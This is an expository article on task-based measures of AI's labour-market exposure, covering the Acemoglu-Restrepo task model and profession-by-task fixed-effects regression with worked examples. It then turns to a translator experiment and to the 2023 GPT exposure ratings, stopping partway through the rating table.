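# Task-based measures of AI exposure and profession-by-task fixed effects

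## Jobs as bundles of tasks

Task-based measures of AI exposure estimate how much artificial intelligence could speed up the work in an occupation. Economists split the occupation into tasks and judge how much AI could speed up each one at equal quality. A task is a unit of work that produces output, such as writing a sales memo. Because exposure measures potential speedup, a job can be highly exposed even if nobody in it uses AI yet or is about to lose work.

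Researchers who measure what AI does, and not only rate what it could do, often pool tasks from several professions. These tasks, such as writing a consultant's slide deck or a data analyst's test memo, differ in many ways unrelated to AI. To account for those differences, researchers commonly use profession-by-task fixed effects, which give each pair of profession and task its own intercept in a regression. The estimate of AI's effect then comes only from comparisons among people doing the same task in the same profession. Both the ratings and the fixed effects treat a job as a bundle of tasks.

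### Why tasks

Economists who studied US wage inequality in the 1990s mostly divided labour into skilled and unskilled, and treated technology as making one or the other more productive. This accounted for the rising pay of graduates relative to everyone else. But as Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) explain in *Tasks at work*, it also implied that technical change favouring skilled workers always raises the real wages of unskilled workers, even as the gap widens. In fact, the real wages of less-educated Americans stagnated or fell. The approach also had no good way to represent a machine taking over something a person used to do. An industrial robot could only enter as more productive capital, which raised everybody's wages.

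Industries that bought computers also hired more graduates. Economists called this "skill-biased technical change", but Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that the phrase only named the correlation without explaining it. Their explanation began with what computers do, which is follow explicit rules. They called a task routine if a machine could accomplish it by following programmed rules, as with bookkeeping calculations or monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. Tasks whose rules nobody could write down were nonroutine, such as driving through city traffic or reading the handwriting on a cheque.

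Most jobs contain both kinds of task, so "which jobs can a machine do?" turned out to be a poor question. Cash machines cannot make polite conversation or verify signatures, but they took over much of the work of bank tellers, who moved towards customer service.

To test the idea, Autor and his co-authors used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which US Department of Labor examiners rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 dimensions. (O*NET, the department's current database of occupations and their tasks, replaced it.) They chose five ratings to represent routine and nonroutine work and ranked jobs against the 1960 distribution. Between 1970 and 1998, as employment shifted between occupations, the average for routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 percentile points and that for routine manual work by 4.3. The average for nonroutine analytic work rose by 6.8 points and that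 for nonroutine interactive work (managing and communicating) by 11.5. Routine work was still growing in the 1960s, before computers spread. Industries with more routine work in 1960 later adopted more computers, although the routine share explained only about a tenth of the variation in adoption among industries.

Autor and colleagues estimated that task shifts could explain about 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates from 1970 to 1998. They attributed almost half of this effect to changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name. A study that treats an occupation such as "secretary" as a fixed set of tasks would miss these changes.

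The distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks has not held up well. Generative AI learns implicit rules from large bodies of examples, so it can do cognitive work that nobody has written instructions for. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) conclude that the distinction no longer suffices. They instead sort tasks into simple and complex ones, according to the knowledge a task requires, how clear its goal is, how much its parts depend on each other and how much context it needs. This changes how tasks are classified, but researchers still divide jobs into tasks and use the economic model built on that approach.

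### The model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the version that most current work uses. It starts from a single final good whose production takes a very large number of tasks. For a smartphone these would include chip design, assembly, quality control, payroll and advertising. Write $x$ for a task and $y(x)$ for the amount of it that gets done. Total output $y$ is

$$y=\left(\frac{1}{M}\int_{\mathcal{T}}\big(M\,y(x)\big)^{\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}}dx\right)^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}}$$

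where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all tasks, $M$ is the size of that set, and the integral adds up over tasks. The parameter $\lambda$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or how easily producers can make up for less of one task with more of another. Acemoglu and colleagues put it between 0 and 1, which makes tasks complements: extra advertising does little for a phone that has no battery.

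Workers or capital can carry out a task, in any mixture:

$$y(x)=A_k\,\psi_k(x)\,k(x)+\sum_g A_g\,\psi_g(x)\,\ell_g(x)$$

Here $k(x)$ is the capital used in task $x$, including software and algorithms as well as equipment, and $\ell_g(x)$ is the labour of workers in skill group $g$. The terms $\psi_k(x)$ and $\psi_g(x)$ are the productivities of capital and of group $g$ in that task, while $A_k$ and $A_g$ are general productivity levels that apply to every task. If no machine can yet do the task, $\psi_k(x)$ is zero.

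The plus sign implies that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, even though the tasks themselves are complements. This is a strong assumption, because many tasks need a person and a tool together. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, defends it for narrowly defined tasks, arguing that a welding robot replaces a human in welding car parts.

Producers then give each task to whichever factor does it at the lowest cost per unit. The final good has a price of 1, a unit of capital costs one unit of it, and a worker in group $g$ costs the wage $w_g$. So the price of task $x$ is

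$$p(x)=\min\left\{\frac{1}{A_k\psi_k(x)},\ \left\{\frac{w_g}{A_g\psi_g(x)}\right\}_{g}\right\}$$

and capital gets the task when $1/(A_k\psi_k(x))\le w_g/(A_g\psi_g(x))$ for every group $g$. As an illustration, an analyst on $40 an hour who writes two memos an hour costs $20 per memo. Software that produces an equally good memo for $19 takes over the task. So does software that produces one for $2.

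### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

To get from assignments to wages, add up the labour that producers want from group $g$ across all the tasks it holds, and set the total equal to $\ell_g$, the labour that the group supplies. Solving for the wage gives

$$w_g=\left(\frac{y}{\ell_g}\right)^{1/\lambda}A_g^{\,1-1/\lambda}\;\Gamma_g^{\,1/\lambda},\qquad \Gamma_g=\frac{1}{M}\int_{\mathcal{T}_g}\psi_g(x)^{\lambda-1}dx$$

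where $\mathcal{T}_g$ is the set of tasks that group $g$ performs. $\Gamma_g$ is the group's task share, a measure of how much of production runs through its hands. Now suppose a new technology takes a few tasks away from the group while $\ell_g$ and $A_g$ stay put. Taking logarithms, the proportional change in the wage is

$$d\ln w_g=\frac{1}{\lambda}\big(d\ln y+d\ln\Gamma_g\big)$$

The change in $\Gamma_g$ is negative because the group has lost tasks, which is the displacement effect. The change in $y$ is positive because some tasks have become cheaper and the economy produces more. This raises demand for the tasks the group still performs, which is the productivity effect. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, if a group loses 4 percent of its task share while output grows by 1 percent, its wage falls by about 6 percent.

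New tasks work in the opposite direction from displacement. When a technology creates work that only people can do, as computers did with programming and systems integration, both $\Gamma_g$ and $y$ increase, so the wage unambiguously rises.

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much the technology lowers the cost of the task. If an analyst costs $20 a memo, software at $19 and software at $2 both displace the analyst from the task, but the first saves 5 percent and the second saves 90 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like the first "so-so". These should worry workers most, because they displace people and generate little new demand to employ them elsewhere.

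Evidence suggests that these forces are large. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 demographic groups of US workers from 1980 to 2016. A group's relative wage fell by 12 percent if it lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, and rose by 8.5 percent if it gained 10 percent in new tasks. The constant in such a regression absorbs any productivity gain that raises all groups' wages equally, so these figures measure how groups' wages changed relative to one another, not whether automation made workers as a whole poorer.

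The wage formula also leaves out the "ripple effects" that the full model tracks, in which displaced workers look for other tasks and push down the pay of the people already doing them. The model also compares one equilibrium with another, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that basic task models move displaced workers smoothly into other work, with no unemployment in between.

### Automation, augmentation and simplification

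In this model, automation means that capital takes over a task people used to perform. Augmentation means that people keep the task and get better at it, as a carpenter does with a better drill. Augmentation can lower the wages of the workers it makes more productive, because the exponent on $A_g$ in the wage formula is negative when $\lambda$ is below 1. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a group earning a tenth of all labour income becomes 10 percent more productive at everything it does. Output rises by about 1 percent, which raises the group's wage by 2 percent, but the $A_g$ term lowers it by 10 percent. Buyers need only slightly more of what these workers make, so its price drops. If every group improved by 10 percent at once, all wages would rise by 10 percent. Because augmentation can reduce wages, Acemoglu and his co-authors object to using "augmenting" as a catch-all name for technology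 used alongside labour.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, add simplification, in which AI lowers the skill that a task requires. In their model an occupation is a bundle of tasks with different weights, and the output of a worker on task $\tau$ is

$$y_\tau=\ell_\tau\,\gamma_\tau\,f(h,r_\tau)+\phi_\tau k_\tau$$

with the last term present only if the task is automatable. Here $\ell_\tau$ is the share of the worker's time that goes to the task, $\gamma_\tau$ is human productivity in it, $h$ is the worker's set of skills, $r_\tau$ is the set of skills the task demands, and $f$ describes how well the two match. $k_\tau$ is capital and $\phi_\tau$ its productivity. Augmentation raises $\gamma_\tau$, which helps everyone in proportion. Automation adds the task to the automatable list. Simplification lowers $r_\tau$, which helps the less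 skilled most. The motive for including it is experimental: in several trials, weaker workers gained more from AI than stronger ones did.

Simplification can hurt the people who already hold the job, because more people qualify for a task when it gets easier. Althoff and Reichardt find that the occupations with the largest employment gains are often those whose relative wages fall the most. In their middle scenario for AI progress, the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 percent and average wages rise by 28 percent. Simplification accounts for most of the fall in the ratio, while automation and augmentation account for most of the rise in average wages.

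In this simulation, automation barely changes relative wages, which is surprising given the US record since 1980. Althoff and Reichardt attribute this to automation leaving workers' comparative advantage mostly unchanged, because a worker whose task goes to capital spends the time on the occupation's remaining tasks. That may not hold for workers whose occupations have few remaining tasks. The result also deserves less weight than estimates from past wages because it is a projection based on language models' ratings of what AI can do to each task.

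### A worked example

An analyst might spend 50 percent of a 40-hour week drafting reports (20 hours), 30 percent checking data (12 hours) and 20 percent meeting clients (8 hours). If AI halves drafting time at equal quality, drafting takes 10 hours and the same week's output takes 30. This saves $0.5\times0.5=25$ percent of total time and raises output per hour by a third. Even if drafting took no time, output per hour would only double, because checking and meetings would still take 20 hours.

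Whether firms now employ more or fewer analysts depends on how much more analysis their clients buy. Suppose wages stay fixed, labour is the only cost, the AI is free and firms pass the whole saving on to clients, so the price falls by 25 percent. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly purchases respond to price.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in output | Change in hours of work |
|---|---|---|
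| 0.5 | +15% | −13% |
| 1 | +33% | 0 |
| 2 | +78% | +33% |

An elasticity of 1 is the break-even point only under these generous assumptions. If labour makes up half of the firm's costs, the price falls by just 12.5 percent, and the elasticity of demand must be about 2.15 for employment to stay the same.

The calculation changes again when AI takes over tasks completely and the firm has to pay for it. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derive the effect on a single establishment $e$:

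$$d\ln\ell_e=\big[-1+(\varepsilon_e\rho_e-1)\,\pi_e\big]\times\text{exposure}_e$$

In this formula, $\ell_e$ is employment outside AI roles and $\varepsilon_e$ is the elasticity of demand for the establishment's product. $\rho_e$ is the rate at which the establishment passes cost changes into its price, and $\pi_e$ is the average proportional cost saving in the tasks that AI takes over. Exposure is the share of the establishment's labour that was doing those tasks. The $-1$ is the displacement effect and the rest is the productivity effect. With exposure of 10 percent, a cost saving of 30 percent, full pass-through and a demand elasticity of 3, employment falls by 4 percent. With the other values unchanged, employment would rise only if the elasticity were above 4.3.

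An establishment can meet that condition by taking customers from its rivals, in which case its own hiring is a poor guide to employment in the whole economy. Restrepo makes this point about studies in which firms that automate grow. The model predicts such growth, which is compatible with a fall in total employment.

### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Exposure, then, does not determine what happens to employment or whether anyone adopts AI. Acemoglu, Autor and their co-authors measured exposure and adoption separately, using data on US online job vacancies from 2010 to 2018, before generative AI. They computed each establishment's exposure from the occupations it employed at the start of the period and tracked adoption through its advertisements for people with AI skills. On one of their three exposure indices, establishments one standard deviation more exposed posted about 15 percent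 more AI vacancies. The more exposed establishments also cut their other hiring. Across whole occupations and industries, though, the researchers detected no effect on employment or wages.

There are two reasons for caution about the fall in hiring. It held up with one exposure index, mostly held up with another and did not hold up with a third. Other researchers, who sorted firms by observed AI investment, found that the firms that invested grew faster than the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the difference between exposure and adoption may explain the conflict. If so, the choice between the two measures can change the estimated effect from negative to positive.

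Exposure may depend on the country as well as the task. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to classify 18,797 O*NET tasks in each of 124 economies by whether current technology, AI or not, could feasibly take over a meaningful share of the labour there. In low-income countries, 43.2 percent of the task-country pairs were exposed by the American standard but not under local conditions, where the machinery or digital records might be missing. The classifications are a model's judgements, but adding the country-specific AI scores improved predictions of firms' reported AI use in 19 of 23 European test countries.

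Adoption can also matter more than exposure for the size of the gains. When Althoff and Reichardt add realistic costs of adopting AI, which are highest for less skilled workers, the average wage gain in their middle scenario shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent.

### Tasks differ before anyone uses AI

All of this is a reason to skip the ratings and instead time people doing real tasks with and without AI. But tasks also differ in length, difficulty and pay. Suppose a budget model takes 60 minutes and pays $30, a short memo takes 20 minutes and pays $20, and AI makes no difference to either. If a quarter of the tasks done with AI are budget models and the rest are memos, while the tasks done without AI have the opposite mix, the AI users average 30 minutes per task and the others 50. A naive comparison would make AI appear to save 20 minutes per task and raise average earnings per minute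 (the fixed payment divided by the time taken) by 40 percent, when the AI users simply did more memos.

Comparing memos only with memos removes this error but leaves another, because professions differ in how quickly they do the same task. A manager may need 35 minutes for a memo that a data analyst finishes in 20, yet plan a project faster than the analyst. The task model allows for this because $\psi_g(x)$ depends on the group and the task together, so each pairing has its own baseline. Isolating the effect of AI therefore requires comparing people within the same profession and task.

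## How a profession-by-task fixed effect works

A single regression can make this comparison for every profession and task at once. Call each profession-task pair a cell, so that data analysts writing a test memo are one cell and managers writing the same memo are another. For each observation $i$, meaning one person doing one task, the regression is

$$y_i=\alpha_{c(i)}+\beta D_i+\varepsilon_i$$

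Here $y_i$ is the outcome, such as minutes taken, and $c(i)$ is the cell the observation belongs to. $D_i$ is 1 if the person had access to AI and 0 if not, $\beta$ is the effect of that access, and the error $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else. The fixed effects are the $\alpha_c$, one intercept per cell. To estimate them, a researcher adds a dummy variable for each cell, equal to 1 for observations in that cell and 0 otherwise. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), for example, has nine cells, because each of its three professions has three tasks of its own. The researcher then uses least squares to find the intercepts and the $\beta$ that minimize the sum of squared errors.

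### Subtracting the cell means

To see what the intercepts do, average the equation over everyone in cell $c$:

$$\bar y_c=\alpha_c+\beta p_c+\bar\varepsilon_c$$

The average of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is just the share of ones, so $p_c$ is the share of people in the cell who had AI (the treated share). Now subtract this from the original equation:

$$y_i-\bar y_c=\beta\,(D_i-p_c)+(\varepsilon_i-\bar\varepsilon_c)$$

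The intercept has gone. What remains is a regression of one deviation on another: how far a person's time was from the cell's average, against how far that person's AI access was from the cell's average. Its slope is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\sum_i (D_i-p_{c(i)})(y_i-\bar y_{c(i)})}{\sum_i (D_i-p_{c(i)})^2}$$

The regression with all the dummies produces exactly this number, by the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem. Under the theorem, a researcher can get the coefficient on one variable by regressing both the outcome and that variable on all the other variables, then regressing the outcome's residuals on the variable's residuals. When the other variables are cell dummies, the residuals are deviations from cell means. The theorem is pure linear algebra, as Ding (2020) stresses in *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, so it holds in any dataset, whether or not $\beta$ has a causal interpretation.

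Subtracting the group means by hand understates the standard errors. Gould, in *Interpreting the intercept in the fixed-effects model*, compares this method with using dummies on a toy dataset of 11 observations in four groups. The slope is 2 each time, but its standard error is 0.54 with dummies and 0.42 after subtracting the means by hand. Software run on the deviations uses 10 degrees of freedom (11 observations less one slope), but the correct number is 6 because the four group means use up another four. Multiplying 0.54 by $\sqrt{6/10}$ gives the 0.42.

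### An example with two tasks

In a hypothetical profession, a short task takes 20 minutes without AI and a long one takes 40. AI saves 5 minutes on either task. Of the 100 people who use AI, 80 get the short task, compared with 20 of the 100 who don't use it.

| Task | AI access | People | Minutes | Minutes minus cell mean | Access minus cell mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 80 | 15 | −1 | 0.2 |
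| Short | No | 20 | 20 | 4 | −0.8 |
| Long | Yes | 20 | 35 | −4 | 0.8 |
| Long | No | 80 | 40 | 1 | −0.2 |

The AI users average 19 minutes per task and the others 36, a raw gap of 17 minutes. Only 5 of those minutes come from AI. The other 12 come from the mix of tasks, because short tasks take 20 minutes less than long ones and make up a share of the AI users' tasks that is 60 percentage points higher.

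The last two columns show how the subtraction removes those 12 minutes. In every row, the deviation in minutes is −5 times the deviation in access, so all 200 people lie on a single line with a slope of −5, and the regression recovers the true saving.

### Additive and interacted effects

With several professions, a researcher could economise by using one set of intercepts for professions and another for tasks:

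$$y_i=\mu+a_{\text{profession}}+b_{\text{task}}+\beta D_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Additive fixed effects for profession and task assume that the gap between two professions is the same on every task. If managers take 15 minutes longer than analysts on a memo, they are assumed to take 15 minutes longer on a project plan too. Cell intercepts don't require this assumption.

Suppose that without AI an analyst takes 20 minutes to write a memo and 50 to write a plan, while a manager takes 35 for either. Both professions average 35 minutes, so the additive model predicts 27.5 minutes for a memo and 42.5 for a plan, whichever profession writes it. Suppose also that each of the four profession-task cells has 100 people and that AI has no effect on completion time. AI is given to 80 percent of the analysts writing memos and 80 percent of the managers writing plans, but to only 20 percent of people in the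 other two cells.

Half of each profession and half of the people on each task then have AI, so the additive intercepts make no adjustment. But the AI users average 30.5 minutes and the others 39.5, because AI went mostly to people doing tasks their profession does well. The additive regression would therefore estimate that AI saves 9 minutes. With a separate intercept for each combination of profession and task, the estimate is zero.

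Interacted effects, meaning one intercept for each combination, are therefore safer, but they need more data. With three professions and three tasks, the additive version has five parameters and the interacted version has nine. With 20 professions and 30 tasks, they have 49 and 600, and many of the 600 combinations will contain only a few people. Researchers who follow industries over several years face the same choice. *Why Adding Fixed Effects May Increase Bias* (2025) gives industry-by-year intercepts as an example of interacted effects.

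If no two professions share a task, task fixed effects and profession-by-task fixed effects are the same. Each task then belongs to only one profession, so one dummy per task is already one dummy per profession-task cell.

### What the intercepts absorb

A cell's intercept absorbs anything that adds the same amount to the outcome of everybody in the cell, with or without AI, such as a longer set of instructions, a higher fee or a panel of graders who mark half a point lower than other panels. The researcher doesn't have to measure these things, or even know about them.

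Because the difference is an amount and not a proportion, it depends on how much a task pays. Suppose two tasks both take 20 minutes, or 15 with AI, but one pays $15 and the other $30. AI raises earnings per minute from $0.75 to $1.00 on the first task and from $1.50 to $2.00 on the second. The intercepts remove the gap in starting pay, but AI's effect in dollars is still twice as large on the better-paid task, even though AI saves the same amount of time on both. Taking the logarithm of earnings solves this, because earnings rise by a third on each task and the logarithm turns equal ratios into equal differences.

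The fixed effect also doesn't remove differences between workers in the same cell. Suppose half the analysts writing a memo need 15 minutes and half need 25, and AI doesn't change either time. If the fast analysts make up 80 percent of the AI users and 20 percent of the others, the AI users will average 17 minutes and the others 23. The regression will then attribute a saving of 6 minutes to AI, even though it only compares workers within the same cell.

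An intercept for each worker would remove fixed differences of this kind, provided that the researcher observes the same worker both with and without AI. *High-Dimensional Fixed Effects Regression* gives an example from a panel of wages, where union members earned 18.3 percent more than other workers in a pooled regression. With an intercept for each worker, the premium fell to 7.8 percent, so more than half of it had come from other differences between members and non-members. Profession-by-task effects can't make this correction, so the researcher has to rely on random assignment or on whatever else is known about the workers.

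### Traits that a whole cell shares

In the same panel, the coefficient on education could not be estimated once each worker had their own intercept. Each worker's schooling was the same in every year, so subtracting the worker's average left only zeros.

The same thing happens to any trait that everyone in a cell shares. Take a variable $G$ that is 1 for agentic tasks (ones that need several steps with outside tools) and 0 for the rest. Each cell contains a single task, so $G$ never varies within a cell. It equals the sum of the dummies for the agentic cells, a relationship called perfect collinearity. If the coefficient on $G$ rose by 5 and the intercept of every agentic cell fell by 5, every prediction would stay the same, so both versions fit the data equally well.

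Statistical software deals with this by dropping a variable, and it matters which one. If the software drops $G$, the regression is the same as before. If it drops one of the cell dummies instead, the output will show a coefficient and standard error for "agentic", but that coefficient is only the difference between the agentic cell whose dummy was dropped and the baseline cell. Listing the cells in another order could change the coefficient or even reverse its sign.

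Whether AI helps more or less on agentic tasks is a different question, and the regression can answer it:

$$y_i=\alpha_{c(i)}+\beta D_i+\theta\,(D_i\times G_{c(i)})+\varepsilon_i$$

AI's effect is $\beta$ on non-agentic tasks and $\beta+\theta$ on agentic ones. The product $D_i\times G$ varies within an agentic cell because only some of the people in it have AI.

### What the constant measures

A regression with a constant and a dummy for every cell has the same collinearity problem, since the dummies always add up to 1. The usual remedy is to leave one dummy out. The constant is then the predicted outcome without AI in the omitted cell, and the coefficient on each remaining dummy is the difference between its cell and the omitted one.

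In Gould's toy dataset, the four group intercepts are 4, 1.5, 8.3 and 14.3. The constant is 4 if group 1 is the omitted group and 14.3 if group 4 is. Stata's fixed-effects command constrains the group effects to average zero across all observations, which gives a constant of 7.55, the average of the four intercepts weighted by group size. The slope is 2 whichever constraint is used.

The constant does matter when turning an effect into a percentage. In the example with two tasks, AI saves 5 minutes. The constant is 20 minutes if the short task is the omitted cell and 40 if the long one is, so dividing by it gives a saving of either 25 or 12.5 percent. But the average time without AI for the whole sample would be 30 minutes, which makes the saving about 17 percent.

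Even for the omitted cell, the constant is a prediction that assumes AI has the same effect in every cell. If AI saves more time in the omitted cell than the regression's single $\hat\beta$ implies, the constant will be lower than the average time of the people in that cell who worked without AI.

### How the regression weights the cells

AI's effect probably differs from cell to cell, and the intercepts don't account for those differences. The regression has only one $\beta$, so it combines the separate effects, and the formula for $\hat\beta$ shows how.

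In a cell of $n_c$ people, $n_cp_c$ have AI, and for them $D_i-p_c$ equals $1-p_c$. The other $n_c(1-p_c)$ people do not, and for them it equals $-p_c$. Write $\hat\delta_c$ for the average outcome of the people with AI minus the average outcome of the people without. Adding up over the cell gives $n_cp_c(1-p_c)\,\hat\delta_c$ in the numerator and $n_cp_c(1-p_c)$ in the denominator. Therefore

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\sum_c n_c\,p_c(1-p_c)\,\hat\delta_c}{\sum_c n_c\,p_c(1-p_c)}$$

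Each cell's weight is its size times $p_c(1-p_c)$, where $p_c$ is the share of people in the cell who have AI. The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is 0.25 when half the people have AI, 0.09 when a tenth do, and zero when everyone or no one does.

Take two cells of 100 people. In cell A, half have AI and it saves them 10 minutes. In cell B, a tenth have AI and it saves them 2. The weights are 25 and 9, and the estimated saving is

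$$\frac{25\times10+9\times2}{25+9}=7.9\text{ minutes}$$

If everyone used AI, the average saving across all 200 people would be 6 minutes. The average among the 60 people who had it is 8.7 minutes, and the regression estimate differs from both averages.

Angrist (1998), in *Estimating the Labor Market Impact of Voluntary Military Service*, derived these weights while studying whether service in the US armed forces raised veterans' later earnings. The data covered men who had applied to enlist, about half of whom did. Angrist grouped them into cells by race, year of birth, schooling, test scores and year of application, then compared veterans with non-veterans in each cell. The average effect on veterans weights each cell by its number of veterans. Regression instead weights it by the variance of veteran status, $p_c(1-p_c)$, where $p_c$ is the share of veterans in the cell. The two sets of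 weights are roughly proportional when these shares are all below one half. When they are all above one half, regression gives the least weight to the groups most likely to serve.

*Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (Słoczyński 2018) splits the same estimate into the average effect on people who had the treatment and the average effect on people who did not. Surprisingly, the larger the treated group, the less weight its own effect gets. In the example with cells A and B, 30 percent of the people have AI, and the effect on them gets 79 percent of the weight.

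This can change the sign of a result. Słoczyński looks at a US job training programme using a sample in which only 1.1 percent of people had taken part. The regression estimates a gain in annual earnings of $794, almost the same as the estimated effect on the participants, $796. But most of the comparison group was much better off than the participants, and the estimated average effect over the whole sample is a loss of $4,930.

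Słoczyński also gives a rule of thumb for how far the regression estimate is from the average effect. The distance is about $|2\rho-1|$ times the gap between the effects for the treated and untreated groups, where $\rho$ is the overall treated share. It is small when the two groups are about the same size. With 30 percent treated, it is about 40 percent of the gap. For cells A and B, the rule gives an estimate of 7.5 minutes, close to the actual 7.9.

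There is something to say for the regression's weights, though. If outcomes vary by the same amount $\sigma^2$ everywhere, the variance of one cell's estimated gap is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_cp_c}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_c(1-p_c)}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n_c\,p_c(1-p_c)}$$

So each cell's weight is proportional to the precision of its estimated effect. Cell B has just 10 AI users, so a researcher has good reason not to give it much weight. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2022), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, show that under this equal-variance condition the regression estimates the weighted average of effects that can be estimated most precisely. Their result covers a single treatment. With several treatments, such as several AI models, each coefficient can also pick up the effects of the others.

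A researcher can get the 6 minutes by multiplying AI access by every cell dummy, which gives each cell its own effect, and then averaging those effects, weighted by cell size. Ding notes that with this method, the standard errors that allow for unequal variances are also nearly right. But the method needs people with and without AI in every cell, and it gives cell B, which has only 10 AI users, as much weight as cell A. The size-weighted average is the right target for predicting what would happen if everyone got AI, even if it is noisier, but the regression's weights are usually fine for learning whether AI has any effect in these cells.

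### Bias and precision

If the treated share is the same in every cell, $p_c(1-p_c)$ cancels from the formula, leaving only cell size. People with AI and people without then have the same mix of professions and tasks, so the raw difference between them equals the within-cell estimate, and leaving out the fixed effects causes no bias. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) makes this point about experiments that randomise separately within groups.

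A randomised experiment still needs the profession-by-task intercepts if it assigns AI at different rates for different tasks. The 17-minute gap could come from a sound experiment that usually assigned AI for the short task and usually withheld it for the long one. Assignment is random within each task, but the pooled comparison is still wrong without the intercepts.

Many experiments assign AI at random without regard to the cells. The treated shares then differ somewhat by luck. Over many repetitions these imbalances would cancel out, so the raw difference is unbiased, although any single experiment may be off in one direction. Here the main job of the fixed effects is to cut noise. With $n$ people of whom a share $p$ have AI, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

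$$\text{SE}(\hat\beta)\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of whatever the regression leaves unexplained. Without cell intercepts, $\sigma$ includes the differences between cells.

Suppose fair coin tosses decide whether each of 200 people gets AI and whether they do the 20-minute or the 40-minute task from the earlier example. Individual times vary around each task's average with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The two task averages lie 10 minutes either side of their common average, so the unexplained standard deviation is $\sqrt{5^2+10^2}=11.2$ minutes without the intercepts and 5 minutes with them. Including the intercepts therefore reduces the standard error of the estimated AI effect from 1.6 minutes to 0.7. Without them, the experimenter would need five times as many people to get the same precision.

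### The 2024 translation experiment

An experiment with professional translators shows the benefits and limits of this approach. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, whose main title the 2025 paper reuses, Merali (2024) recruited 300 translators through Freelancer and Fiverr to translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, with a third working in each language. After a baseline task without help, each translator did five more short texts, each taking about ten minutes. Merali randomly assigned the translators to one of 13 language models or to a control group without AI, and three experienced translators graded each translation on a seven-point scale.

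Among the models of the time, those trained with more computing power helped translators more. For every tenfold increase in training compute, translators finished 12.3 percent sooner and their grades rose by 0.25 points. Less skilled translators, defined as those slower than the median on the baseline task, saved 21.1 percent of their time, compared with 4.9 percent for the faster ones. The largest model in the study was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed, so these numbers are out of date.

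Merali also pooled all 13 models and compared them with the control group, once without fixed effects and once with additive dummies for language and task. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | No dummies | Language and task dummies |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on grade | 0.20 (0.14) | 0.24 (0.10) |
| Constant, grade | 4.51 | 5.11 |
| R-squared, grade | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| Effect of AI on seconds taken | −187 (51) | −189 (51) |
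| Constant, seconds | 601 | 500 |
| R-squared, seconds | 0.009 | 0.030 |

R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression explains. For grades, it rises from almost nothing to nearly half when the dummies are added, mostly because of language. Arabic translations scored 1.68 points lower than Spanish ones and Hindi translations 0.58 points higher, while the five texts differed by less than half a point. We can't tell from the dummies whether the Arabic translators did worse work or had stricter graders, but this doesn't matter for estimating AI's effect because the language dummy absorbs the difference either way.

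With 48 percent of the variation explained, the unexplained standard deviation falls to about 72 percent of its old value. The standard error falls in proportion, from 0.14 to 0.10, as the formula predicts. Reaching that precision without the dummies would have taken almost twice as many translations. The estimate moves from about 1.4 standard errors above zero to about 2.4, past the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both standard errors are probably too small, however, because the ordinary formula treats one translator's five texts as unrelated observations.

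The coefficient hardly changes, going from 0.20 to 0.24. Nearly all the translators worked on the same five texts, so the mix of tasks was almost identical with AI and without. The mix of languages could differ by chance, and a share of Arabic translators two or three percentage points higher among the AI users would be enough to explain the change.

Language and task explain only about 2 percent of the variation in how long a translation took, so adding the dummies leaves the standard error for time taken at 51 seconds.

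The omitted cell matters when the constant is used to express the effect as a percentage. Without dummies, the constant is the control group's average, 601 seconds, and the AI users were 31 percent faster. With dummies, the constant is 500 seconds, the predicted time for a Spanish translator doing the first text without AI. The effect is almost unchanged, but dividing it by 500 would give a saving of 38 percent, even though AI had not become any more useful.

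By using additive dummies, Merali assumes that if one text is harder than another in Arabic, it is harder by the same amount in Hindi. This may well be false, since a literary passage and an economics abstract could pose different problems in different languages. But the same people did all the texts and assignment was random, so the assumption should not bias the estimate of AI's effect and at most makes it somewhat less precise.

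The small control group reduced precision more. Of the 1,500 translations in these regressions, 1,392 came from people with AI and only 108 from people without it. With a treated share $p$ of 93 percent, $p(1-p)$ is 0.067, compared with 0.25 for an even split. An even split of the same 1,500 translations would have roughly halved the standard error again, to about 0.05. Merali needed most of the translators to compare 13 models with one another, which left few for comparing AI with no AI.

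## Rating the AI exposure of every task in the US economy

An experiment can time people on a handful of tasks, but O*NET lists almost 19,000. To cover them all, researchers ask people or language models to read each task's description and judge how much AI could speed it up. The most influential ratings date from 2023. Later researchers have mostly kept the same scale but changed the raters, the instructions or the AI system whose effect is being judged.

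### The 2023 ratings

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) sorts tasks into four classes based on whether a large language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do the task at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model can't halve the time at equal quality | Repairing faulty equipment |
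| E1 | The model alone can halve the time | Translating a text |
| E2 | The model alone can't, but software built on it could | Searching a company's internal documents |
| E3 | The model could if it also handled images | Reading text from a PDF |

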